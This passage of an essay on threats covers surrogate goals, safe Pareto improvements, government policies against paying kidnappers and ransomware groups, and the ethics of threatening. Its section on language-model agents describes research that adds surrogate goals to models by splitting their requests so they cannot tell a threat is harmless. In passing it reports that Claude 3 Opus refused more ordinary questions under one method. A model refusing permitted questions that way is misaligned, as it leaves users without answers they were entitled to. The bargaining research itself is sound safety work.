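A badly chosen surrogate goal can itself cause harm. Baumann chose spheres of a kind that hardly ever exist so that Alice wouldn't spend her life preventing them. She could also care only about spheres made as a result of a threat, but then she would have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade. The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the real one. If Alice chose to care about preventing murder, Bob could attack both goals at once by threatening to kill her. Even if the goals are unrelated, Bob might threaten both to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making Alice's dislike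 grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening a bigger one instead.

The harmless threat should be as attractive to threateners as the one it replaces. If platinum becomes cheap, Alice may attract more threats, and if it becomes scarce, Bob may go back to threatening her life. Baumann's later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), adds that a threatener may have private information about how burdensome each threat would be for it, so Alice may not be able to make the two threats equally attractive.

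Other people's interests also complicate the choice. Alice's relatives want her to live too, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, and Bob may prefer to threaten her life. Another problem is that once Alice really hates platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to remove it. Yudkowsky, who independently thought of something similar, regarded this instability as a fatal flaw. Baumann thinks Alice could overcome it by committing not to change her goals again.

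### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off. To know whether a change qualifies, one usually has to predict what would have happened without it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that leave every party at least as well off no matter how the original game would have gone. They call these safe Pareto improvements, and surrogate goals are a special case.

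In their main example, two countries both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative whose judgment it trusts. A representative can demand or yield the desert, with or without an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war. If only one has an army, it invades the other, gaining 5 while the other loses 5. Each representative therefore does better with an army, whatever the other does.

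The countries can agree to give their representatives new instructions not to raise an army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as though it were a war. The following table gives the first country's payoff first.

| Demands | Original game, with armies | New game, as the representatives score it | New game, as the countries experience it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | -3, -3 | -3, -3 | 1, 1 |
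| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument that this is safe depends on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, so in the original game they would have raised armies, and only the choice between demanding and yielding was in doubt. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second and third columns are identical, so a pair of representatives who would have gone to war will now both make unarmed demands. In that case each country gets 1 instead of -3, and in every other case it gets what it would have got in the original game.

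Neither country has to estimate the chance of war or agree on who deserves the desert. If each representative would have demanded it one time in four, war would have broken out once in 16 encounters, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If they would never have fought, the instructions make neither country worse off. But each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's. Otherwise, the other could tell its representative to bring an army and invade.

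The same reasoning lets a third party compare two games without predicting how people would play either. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a friend who decides which of two versions of Chicken two people will play. The second version has the same structure as the first, but every payoff is doubled and then raised by 4. Each outcome in the second version is better for both players than the matching outcome in the first, so the friend should choose the second even with no idea who will swerve.

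### Surrogate goals in language models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can be made to behave as if they had surrogate goals. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents built on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. The agents' surrogate goal was to prevent the threatener from burning its own money.

They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money on spreading rumours about his business, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount. A successful method would make the model give in to the second threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the first. The researchers compared four methods:

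- **Prompting:** Instructions explain surrogate goals to the model and tell it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the matching ordinary threat, and responds to the translation. Each step is a separate request.
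- **Three steps with a trained translator:** This works in the same way, but uses a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The requests are separate so that the model doesn't know it is responding to a surrogate threat. If it knew that burning the money would hurt nobody, it might refuse more often, for the same basic reason that the target has a motive to cheat.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in, then averaged the squared differences between the two rates. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to the desired behaviour, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method noticeably changed how models responded to ordinary threats.

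The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, money might burn without anyone making a threat, and a model with a badly implemented goal might go to unreasonable lengths to save it. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The maximum was about 9 points for fine-tuning, and for prompting it was a little over 5 when the model reasoned in writing before answering and more than 10 when it didn't. Prompting also lowered some scores on general tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected.

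These results show that the behaviour is feasible, but the task was easy. The models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real business owner could also answer rumours with advertisements, and it isn't clear what response to burning money would match that. The researchers also had to adjust the models' starting behaviour. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. The models tested are also much less capable than those of 2026. More importantly, the experiment involved no real threatener, so it provides no evidence that one would trust the surrogate goal and switch to threatening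 it.

### How often safe improvements exist

Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2021 that deciding whether a game has a safe improvement is NP-complete under their assumptions, so no known method is fast for every large game. More recent work makes safe improvements easier to find by giving the players more ways to commit.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use token games, in which players choose symbols instead of acting and commit beforehand to what each combination of symbols will lead to. This can help in one version of Chicken. If both players dare, they crash and each gets -9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The payoffs add up to -18 in a crash and 6 in every other outcome.

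The players each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices together. If both wrote "dare", then instead of crashing they choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay 24 to an outsider. This leaves each with -9, the same as a crash, so their reasons for daring or swerving don't change. The outsider has to buy the right to the 24 in advance. If each player dares one time in six, the chance of a payout is one in 36 and the right is worth 2/3, which the players can share whatever happens. The outsider is making an ordinary bet, so only the players are guaranteed to be better off.

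This scheme could also work in the running example if the payoffs were money. The payoffs total 0 whether the threatener stays away or the target complies, and fall to -55 only if the threatener carries out the threat. An outsider could buy the right to receive 55 in place of the harm, with the target paying 50 of it. Payments between the threatener and the target alone would not be enough under Sauerberg and Oesterheld's conditions, because two outcomes already reach the highest possible total and divide it differently.

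To find out how common such improvements are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Improvements were considerably more frequent and larger when players of token games could destroy some of their own payoff or pay each other, and payments helped most. Under a stronger assumption about which actions players would rule out, the share of games with an improvement rose by 11 to 53 percent, depending on the method. Random payoffs don't closely resemble those in real disputes, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often they would work in practice.

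A game may also have several safe improvements that favour different players, so the players may fight over which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tended to make these disputes harder to resolve, because they let the players divide the gains in more ways. Changing the representatives' goals, as in the desert example, tended to lead to disputes that were easier to resolve.

### What remains unsolved

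A surrogate goal doesn't stop the target from complying. In the running example, a delegate who complies still hands over 10, and the threatener can use the 10 to make further threats. Baumann accepts this and presents surrogate goals as a way to avoid the worst outcome, to be used alongside other protections.

A safe Pareto improvement also guarantees only that the parties will be no worse off than if they had behaved as they otherwise would. If the target would have complied, a surrogate goal leaves it with the same -10, even though an early and visible commitment to refuse might have got it 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda discusses a version of this limitation that Oesterheld himself identified.

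The parties may also change their behaviour because they expect the arrangement to protect them. If a failed negotiation no longer leads to disaster, each has less reason to be moderate. A threatener would have little reason to accept a surrogate goal if the target used this protection to adopt a tougher policy. One condition the agenda considers is that each party must make the same demands as it would have made if the other had not taken part in the arrangement. It also suggests that a target may need to adopt its surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. The delegate who then sets the policy will care about the threats it might provoke, whereas an owner already safe from them might be reckless.

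A surrogate goal can be combined with probabilistic refusal. If the delegate complies just under a third of the time, the threatener still doesn't benefit from making a threat. If it makes one anyway, the target's average loss is about 3.3 instead of 37, because the target loses something only when the delegate complies. This requires the threatener to believe both that the delegate cares about the harmless act as much as the real harm and that it will usually refuse anyway.

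## What happens when governments refuse to pay kidnappers and ransomware groups

Several governments have an official policy of refusing to pay kidnappers, and some are now trying to extend it to ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until somebody pays. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether refusing to comply deters threats. In theory, refusal works only if the people making threats know about it, believe it, and gain nothing from a threat that fails. If they can't tell which targets will pay, enough of the targets also have to refuse.

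*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the American policy on kidnapping to a press conference in March 1973, rather than to an attempt at deterrence. The terrorist group Black September had seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who shot Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this, he said the United States would not give in to blackmail, and his answer became the general rule. The kidnappers heard the news and murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official within hours.

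Before that, the United States had expected host governments to get its diplomats back, and several did so by making concessions. Brazil freed 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, and later 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. These growing numbers suggest that complying invites bigger demands, although kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to negotiate. Kidnappings had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, which Jenkins attributes more to the often brutal suppression of the kidnapping groups than to either government's policy on concessions.

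### Do kidnappers avoid countries that refuse?

In 2012, David Cohen, the American undersecretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, said that kidnappers seemed to prefer not to take American or British hostages. He thought this was almost certainly because they knew they wouldn't get a ransom.

Simple counts don't show that refusing to pay deters kidnapping. In a database of terrorist incidents from 1970 to 2016, Jenkins found 356 kidnappings of Americans, 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a policy paper from an American think tank, covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

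However, these counts don't adjust for how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach. There may have been more Americans in dangerous places, and groups hostile to American foreign policy had other reasons to seize them. The numbers are also small, from one to 19 Americans a year, so any change after 1973 is hard to see.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, asked a different question: do kidnappings become more frequent after kidnappers win concessions? They treated kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate, and estimated when that rate shifted and how it responded to the kidnappers' earlier successes. They did this for three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries reported to make concessions. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which somebody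 made a concession:

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reported to make concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978. They conclude that the United States and Britain avoided an 87 percent increase after 2001 by refusing to pay. This conclusion is about kidnappings that didn't happen, so it is compatible with Americans still being the most frequent victims.

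The table also shows that the two policies differ little in practice. Even in the ten countries reported to make concessions, kidnappers got something in fewer than one case in four. At that rate, threats would not be worthwhile in the running example, because refusals would exceed the two-thirds limit. But kidnapping is still profitable at a success rate of 23.8 percent if a concession is worth more than about 3.2 times what the kidnappers lose when they fail. At 10.7 percent, it has to be worth more than about 8.3 times that loss. Refusing would therefore deter kidnappers for whom the ratio is between these figures, provided they choose victims by nationality and want only the concession.

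There are reasons to be cautious about the estimated effect. Successful negotiations and later kidnappings may both increase because a group has become stronger or moved into a new area. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers, for example, were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Two of the three groups of countries also overlap too heavily to be separate tests, since eight of the ten countries reported to make concessions belong to the European Union.

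Secret payments also make it hard to judge how well refusal works. Kidnappers know whether they received a ransom, but researchers often have to rely on denials from the people who may have paid it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would help free Americans held in Lebanon. As some hostages came home, the kidnappers seized others, which gave them more hostages to trade. Anyone relying on the American government's public statements at the time would have counted the new kidnappings as a failure of refusal, when they were at least partly a result of complying.

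Kidnappers may also take whoever is available. In some countries, criminal gangs seize people and then sell them to terrorist groups. Jenkins describes a 2015 study in which Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point, the American military academy, found that nationality influenced what happened to hostages but didn't appear to influence who was taken.

If so, comparing nationalities is a poor test of deterrence. A ransom paid for an Italian makes every foreigner who might be Italian more valuable to a gang, while an American refusal slightly lowers the value of anyone who might be American. Foreigners share both the harm and the benefit, as did the shopkeepers whom the extortionist couldn't tell apart. Refusal could therefore reduce the total number of kidnappings without making Americans any safer than Italians.

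Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, although he admits that his support for this judgment is weak. His judgment seems right, because several governments and companies that paid faced more kidnappings and higher demands, but nobody has clearly shown that kidnappers left a country's citizens alone because its government refused.

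### Kidnappers who don't know, believe or care

Some kidnappers have probably never heard of the policy. Jenkins attributes 18 of the 356 American cases to remote tribal groups or to individuals, some of them mentally ill. Others have reason to doubt that the policy is followed. In 2014, Qatar negotiated the release of the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis from a branch of al-Qaeda in Syria. Everyone involved denied that a ransom was paid, but Qatar had reportedly arranged payments for European hostages, and nobody explained what the kidnappers had received instead.

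The more serious problem is that a refusal may suit the kidnappers. A kidnapping brings publicity whether or not anyone pays, and hostages can shield a group from bombing. Terrorists sometimes make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government. The Islamic State murdered some hostages partly to attract recruits and sold others for ransom. Such a group may gain more from killing an American than from leaving him alone. If so, it is like the willing killer, whom no policy of refusal would deter.

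### What refusal costs the hostages

Americans and Britons have done much worse in captivity than other Westerners. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from the European Union, not counting Britain, but only 33 percent of the Britons and 25 percent of the Americans. Of the 90 Western hostages murdered between 2001 and 2016, 41 were American and 14 were British. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but all four Americans it held there died.

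Part of this difference must come from the jihadists' hatred of the United States and Britain, which were at war with them. But policy probably matters too. By Loertscher and Milton's figures, jihadists murdered 32 percent of their British hostages, while other kidnappers murdered 6 percent of theirs. Jenkins notes that some of the other kidnappers wanted cash and got it from private parties. Of the 16 deaths of French hostages in New America's database, 12 came after the French government tried to take a harder line in 2010. But that line included more rescue attempts, and several of the deaths resulted from raids or reprisals for them.

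A rough calculation shows how much deterrence would be needed to make up for this. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists executed 47 percent of American hostages and 12 percent of other Westerners. Suppose there would be 100 kidnappings if a government refused to pay and 187 if it conceded, the high end of Brandt and colleagues' estimate. At these execution rates, 47 hostages would die under refusal and about 22 under concessions. Refusal would save lives only if more than about 25 percent of American hostages would still be killed when their government conceded. That is possible, given how much their captors hated them, but it isn't obvious.

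The calculation leaves out everyone other than the hostage. More kidnappings also mean more people in captivity, and terrorists spend ransoms on further violence. Uruguay's urban guerrillas, the Tupamaros, needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentina's guerrillas could get that much from a single kidnapping. Freeing prisoners can put dangerous people back on the streets. These are good reasons to refuse even if kidnappers ignore the policy, but they don't show that refusing deters kidnappers.

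### When relatives and companies can pay

A government's commitment not to make concessions binds only that government. The American policy never stopped families or employers from paying, and other governments have often made concessions to free Americans. In 1985, hijackers holding an American airliner in Lebanon demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. The United States made no concessions except a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon. The American refusal can't have mattered much to the hijackers, because Israel released some of the prisoners during the negotiations and 700 more after the last hostages came home, though it denied any connection.

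If a government refuses to pay but private parties are willing to, kidnappers can demand ransom from them instead. When Argentina's government refused guerrillas' demands in the early 1970s, the guerrillas turned to companies, and the ransoms they demanded rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Foreign companies brought their expatriate staff home, so the guerrillas kidnapped local employees, whom the companies felt equally obliged to save.

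Like the selfish shopkeeper, relatives have little reason to join a refusal to pay that mostly protects strangers, and here the risk falls on their own child. A government handles many cases over many years, so it can consider the strangers' safety too, but only by asking one family to bear the loss for everyone else.

The government could try to stop the family from paying by making payment a crime. American officials warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they might be prosecuted for paying. Many people would find such a prosecution repugnant, so a kidnapper can expect prosecutors to hesitate. In 2015, President Obama said publicly that the government would not prosecute families. This was humane, but it also confirmed to kidnappers that relatives could pay without being prosecuted.

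Kidnapping can be rare even where families pay. In the United States, relatives routinely pay domestic kidnappers, often with help from the FBI, but the police usually catch the kidnappers and the courts punish them severely. Arrest takes away the gain from a successful threat, whereas refusal works only by making the threat fail. Relying on arrest also requires no sacrifice from the hostage's family. But kidnappers flourish mainly where the police can't reliably catch them.

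### Italy's freeze on family assets

Italy tried to stop families from paying kidnappers. Law 82 of 15 March 1991 required the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnapping victims and their families, which magistrates could previously do at their discretion. It also restricted insurance against kidnapping, and The Irish Times' *The ransom option* reports that the law made it a crime to try to negotiate with kidnappers. A family with no access to its money can't easily pay, so in principle the law makes its refusal believable even if the family would rather pay.

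Most of the fall in kidnappings came before the 1991 law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia's part in these crimes, count an average of 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994, a period that was mostly over when the law passed. Official figures show 631 people kidnapped between 1969 and 1991 and only 38 from then until the late 1990s, but comparing those totals credits the law with a decline that was already well under way.

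Barbieri and Mete treat the freeze as only part of the explanation. The drugs trade had become a safer way for the mafia to make money. Television had also made kidnapping an embarrassment for a weak government, which responded with force. At Luino, the armed forces killed an entire gang before it could carry out a planned abduction.

The kidnapping of Cesare Casella shows the limits of both paying a ransom and freezing a family's accounts. Kidnappers seized him in January 1988, and his family paid a billion lire that August. The kidnappers kept him, called the money a first instalment and asked for more. A magistrate then froze the family's accounts, three years before the law required it. Casella escaped on his own in January 1990, after police had captured one of the kidnappers in a staged ransom delivery.

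*Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) provides more detailed evidence from Sardinia, using 134 kidnappings between 1960 and 2010 that the victims survived. After the law, cases tended to be either very short or very long, and the long ones averaged about 200 days. Some kidnappers may have hurried to get cash before the authorities could act, while other families may have needed months to collect money through friends. After allowing for a general trend towards longer captivity, a kidnapping under the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day.

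This result is fragile. Only about 13 percent of the cases came after the law, and the law's effect on duration was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which left out the trend. Detotto and colleagues also report a significant effect on the frequency of kidnappings lasting four days or less, but the estimate is practically zero (6.54 × 10⁻⁴⁸) and its standard error is about 70 times as large, so it is not a useful measure of the effect's size.

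Families could also evade the law by not reporting a kidnapping, which would make the official figures fall even if the crime didn't. Barbieri and Mete say that families reported almost all kidnappings, though a quick abduction that ends at a cash machine would be easy to miss. In *Ransom Kidnapping*, a later encyclopedia entry, Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but may affect how long captivity lasts and how many victims die. The Italian law probably helped to keep kidnapping rare, but it is hard to credit it with much of the original decline.

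### Ransomware

Ransomware groups seem easier to deter. Most of them want money, and locking a company's files earns them little if the company won't pay. But negotiators from the security company Sygnia said in TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* that some attackers want data or disruption for geopolitical reasons, and a payment ban wouldn't affect them.

Ransomware is hard to deter by refusing to pay because attackers can carry out their threat with almost no effort. A kidnapper has to guard and feed a hostage, but locked files stay locked without further work. The attacker's main expense is breaking in. If that costs 1% of the ransom, attacks are profitable as long as more than one victim in 100 pays, so almost everyone would have to refuse before attackers had a reason to stop.

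Existing bans on ransomware payments are very limited. North Carolina and Florida forbid state agencies and local governments to pay, and in 2023 dozens of governments in the International Counter Ransomware Initiative declared that their own national institutions should not pay. Neither the laws nor the declaration stops private companies from paying. The declaration is also only a policy statement, with no penalty for a government that breaks it.

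Britain has proposed something broader. The Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) responded to a consultation that ran from January to April of that year. The Home Office had consulted on three measures:

- a ban on payments by the public sector and by operators of critical national infrastructure
- a "payment prevention regime" for other victims
- compulsory reporting of attacks

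The ban would cover the National Health Service, local councils and schools. Quinn's *UK Gov To Crack Down on Ransomware Payouts* reports that 72 percent of respondents supported it. Under the second measure, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, other victims would have to tell the authorities before paying, and the authorities would check the proposed payment. In February 2026 the plans were not final, and a targeted ban was the most likely result, according to *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin.

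A targeted ban would be visible, and public bodies might find it easier to comply with than relatives would, because they have auditors and spend public money. But attackers can usually tell which organizations the ban covers. If they believe a hospital won't pay, they can attack a private company instead, as Argentina's guerrillas did when they turned from the government to business. Hospitals would be safer, but the total number of attacks might hardly change. And if attackers doubt that a government would let a hospital's systems stay down while patients are at risk, they have a reason to attack one and see whether it pays.

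Total payments are not enough to tell whether such bans work. Recorded payments might fall because more victims refuse, but also because victims have better backups, police have broken up a large group, or people have started paying in secret. Counts of attacks have similar problems, since victims who pay secretly have little reason to report the attack. Compulsory reporting would help if victims complied. The most useful study would compare public bodies under a ban with similar bodies elsewhere, before and after the ban began, and include nearby private firms to see whether attackers had moved on to them.

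When a ban fails to deter an attack, the victim suffers most of the harm. The Home Office acknowledged that its measures could fall especially hard on small businesses without specialist insurance or expert help, which might lose their data if they refused to pay and face penalties if they paid in secret. During the consultation, people also worried that the law would punish victims a second time and that banks might be liable for processing illegal payments. Guy Segal of Sygnia, a firm that negotiates with attackers, called blanket refusal a privilege that governments have. His work gives him an interest in the issue, but a small company may well not survive a few weeks without its records.

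A government that wants such victims to refuse for everyone's benefit could share the cost by paying for emergency technical help and part of their losses. This money would make refusing easier and, unlike a ransom, wouldn't reward the attacker. But some victims might then spend less on protecting themselves, so the government would have to require reasonable precautions.

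## Why making threats is held to be wrong, and whether laws are threats

A ban on ransom payments itself relies on a threat to penalize crime victims who pay. Anyone who thinks threats are wrong in general must either object to such a law or explain how it differs from a kidnapper's threat.

One common argument against making threats is only strategic. If targets reason well, they will refuse, and the threatener will end up with -5 when it could have had 0. This argument gives the threatener no reason to spare a target who will comply, and many real targets do. The moral arguments are meant to apply even when the threat works and the threatener gets 10.

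### Harm that benefits nobody

Carrying out the threat in the running example leaves the two parties worse off by 55 in total and benefits neither, whereas a burglar at least gains what he steals. This is a good objection to carrying out threats, but a threat that succeeds destroys nothing, because it is never carried out. Reichberg and Syse (2018), in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, point out that threats by themselves do no direct and tangible harm, and that a threat between states can leave room to negotiate and so prevent a war.

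The objection then becomes one about risk. If one threat in ten fails, each target faces an average loss of 5 from the threatened harm, on top of what it gives up by complying. It is debatable whether a risk that came to nothing is itself a harm. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein 1999) describes a New York case about DES, a drug that many women had taken during pregnancy. The court made manufacturers pay according to the risk they had created for the public, even if they could prove that they hadn't caused the plaintiff's injury. Most courts have rejected this idea. Even if risk is a harm, some risks are worth imposing. A threat that carries a small chance of a terrible war may be acceptable if it is likely to stop an invasion, but a kidnapper's threat has no such justification.

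### Using what people care about against them

Kidnappers can get more from a parent who loves her child than from one who doesn't, so threats penalise people for caring about things and give them a reason to hide what they care about.

But many harmless incentives also rely on what people dislike. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, gives the example of a basketball coach who threatens to make her players run laps if they are late for practice. Nobody thinks she wrongs them, so we need to know how she differs from a mugger.

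White argues that a wrongful threat makes the target responsible for the threatener's good behaviour. In his example, Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or he'll be sorry. Green ought not to beat Brown up whether or not he goes there, but her threat leaves it up to him to make sure she doesn't. The coach, by contrast, has every right to order laps, so she isn't making her players responsible for keeping her from doing wrong.

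Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, looks instead at the threatener's power over the target. Suppose a man falsely tells you that your neighbour plans to attack you. If the man instead says, just as falsely, that he will attack you himself, you may be no more frightened, but he may now have committed an assault. Anderson argues that the first lie changes only what you believe, while the second uses the speaker's power over you. That power may come from his size, his weapons, or what other people have done. A mugger seldom has to prove that he means it, because earlier muggers have shown that such threats are serious. Someone who threatens to pick your pocket has no such power, since you can move your wallet.

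Two cases from White suggest that power can't be the whole explanation. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee unless he hands in his reports by the end of the day, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres. He would much rather lose the tyres than the job, so the permissible threat puts more pressure on him. The difference is that she has a right to fire him but not to damage his car. Anderson can say that every use of such power needs a justification and that employers have one for firing people. But then, as White argues, we need to know what the supervisor is entitled to do before we can say whether she wrongs her employee.

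### Consent

People who give in to a threat often say they had no choice, and the law sometimes recognizes this claim. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening force in violation of the United Nations Charter.

It is hard to say exactly what is missing from consent given under threat, because someone who hands a mugger her wallet understands her situation and makes a sensible decision. Harry Frankfurt held that a threat coerces a person if she can't resist her desire to avoid the harm and would prefer not to act on that desire. White replies that the mugger's victim has no objection to acting on her desire to live, but objects to being in the situation at all.

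The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil argues that consent is invalid if the other person has taken away an option one has a right to, such as a mugging victim's option of keeping both his money and his life. This fits the supervisor example, because an employee has a right to undamaged tyres but no right to keep his job while ignoring his work. In White's counterexample, a property appraiser breaks a promise to come on a certain day and says she must come a day earlier. The owner had a right to the original date, but he can still validly agree to the new one. One could reply that the appraiser didn't withdraw the first date to make the owner accept the second, whereas the mugger takes away the safe option to make the victim hand over his money.

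Even if threats override consent, some may be justified. A person who tells an attacker to stop or be shot doesn't need the attacker's consent.

### If everyone made threats

Suppose everyone makes threats as often as they receive them, and targets refuse one threat in ten. With the payoffs of the running example, a threatener gains 8.5 on average and a target loses 14. Someone who plays each role once is 5.5 worse off on average than if nobody made threats, even though each person gains by making them. This leaves out what people would spend on guards and on making their threats believable.

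Reichberg and Syse also describe problems that appear later. A state that signs an agreement under threat will probably break it at the first opportunity, so the threatener has to keep renewing the threat. Humiliation also makes people resist agreements they might otherwise have accepted. In the nineteenth century, Western powers sent warships into East Asian ports and threatened to shell the cities unless their rulers signed treaties, and people there still resent it.

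But the Western powers gained from this. A state with warships, facing states without them, nearly always makes the threats and is hardly ever their target, so it can't expect to gain from a world without threats. To persuade it, we have to appeal to fairness. The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of threat. If people threatened only aggressors, and this kept aggression down, nearly everyone would be better off.

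### Defensive threats and nuclear deterrence

Reichberg and Syse try to say which threats of force are legitimate by adapting just war theory, a tradition of thought about when states may go to war and how they may fight. They propose seven conditions:

- The target has committed or is planning a wrong that could merit the threatened response.
- The matter is serious enough.
- The threatener has the standing to make the threat and a legitimate reason to be involved.
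- It is aiming at a stable peace for everyone concerned.
- The target can understand the threat.
- The threatener won't follow compliance with new demands on the same issue.
- The penalty is not something that the laws of war or human rights conventions prohibit.

The threatener in the running example fails the first condition, because the target has done nothing wrong. A state warning off an invader could meet all seven conditions. In general, Reichberg and Syse hold that if a state may use force, it may also threaten force, and that it should often threaten first because war ought to be a last resort. They allow an exception where a warning would make things worse. For example, a warlord who learns that a neighbouring state is about to intervene might kill civilians faster.

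The last condition is the most disputed. A nuclear power may threaten to destroy an enemy's cities, although most moral views forbid killing so many civilians even in retaliation. Critics of deterrence rely on the wrongful intentions principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez applied this principle to nuclear weapons in 1987, arguing that a leader who makes the threat sincerely has already chosen to kill if it fails, even though he hopes it will succeed.

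Kavka took the other side. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an attack that kills a million people if no nuclear threat is made. With the threat, the chance is 1 percent, but an attack would lead to retaliation and two million deaths in all. The threat reduces the expected number of deaths from 100,000 to 20,000. A leader who refuses to make it avoids a wicked intention but leaves other people at greater risk of dying. The figures are invented, and the argument depends on real ones. Nobody knows how much nuclear threats have reduced the chance of war, or how much the weapons have increased it through accidents and misunderstandings.

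Reichberg and Syse agree with Finnis and his colleagues that the intention is wrong, but they consider it much less serious than the killing. They apply the same reasoning to smaller threats. A country badly hurt by another's unfair trade must not threaten war over it, because economic harm doesn't justify war. They also criticise President Trump's 2017 threat of "fire and fury" against North Korea. If he meant it literally, he was threatening a massive attack in response to further threats, and words alone can't justify such an attack.

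Reichberg and Syse argue that bluffing may still be wrong as a form of lying, even if a leader who never means to retaliate has no wicked intention, and that bluffs are hard to keep up. They are also wary of leaving it unclear whether one would retaliate. To make retaliation seem possible, a state has to build the weapons and train people to use them, and somebody may then use them by mistake.

Bluffs also show that the threatener's intention isn't the target's main complaint. In another of White's examples, Gray says she will break Black's finger unless he tells her something she has no right to know, and he tells her. He has much the same complaint against her whether or not she meant the threat. *Why coercion is wrong when it's wrong* links threats to bad intentions differently, arguing that threatening to do wrong gives the threatener a motive to adopt the intention she has announced.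 On this account, Gray's bluff is dangerous partly because it gives her a reason to mean it.

It also matters whether the threat is meant to deter or to compel. A deterrent threat that works does no damage, so Reichberg and Syse think a state might be justified in threatening disproportionate harm in an extreme case, if the threat were very likely to prevent a grave wrong. A state trying to compel another often has to start hurting it first, so it needs a stronger justification. Reichberg and Syse see no sound basis for threatening indiscriminate harm, such as the destruction of a city.

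### The puzzle of blackmail

If a threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong, blackmail is hard to explain. Telling a woman that her husband is having an affair is usually lawful, and so is asking him for money, but offering him silence in exchange for payment is a crime.

Finkelstein's main example has this form. Abigail and Burt are having an affair and want the same job. Abigail threatens to tell Burt's wife about the affair if he applies, although she wants to keep it secret and telling would therefore hurt her too. If Burt had visibly committed to applying whatever she said, she would have had no reason to threaten him, so she is making a threat under the precommitment test. Suppose instead that a friend of Burt's wife says she will tell the wife unless he ends the affair, and that she really would. The friend is giving him a warning, and he is better off because he can act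 on it.

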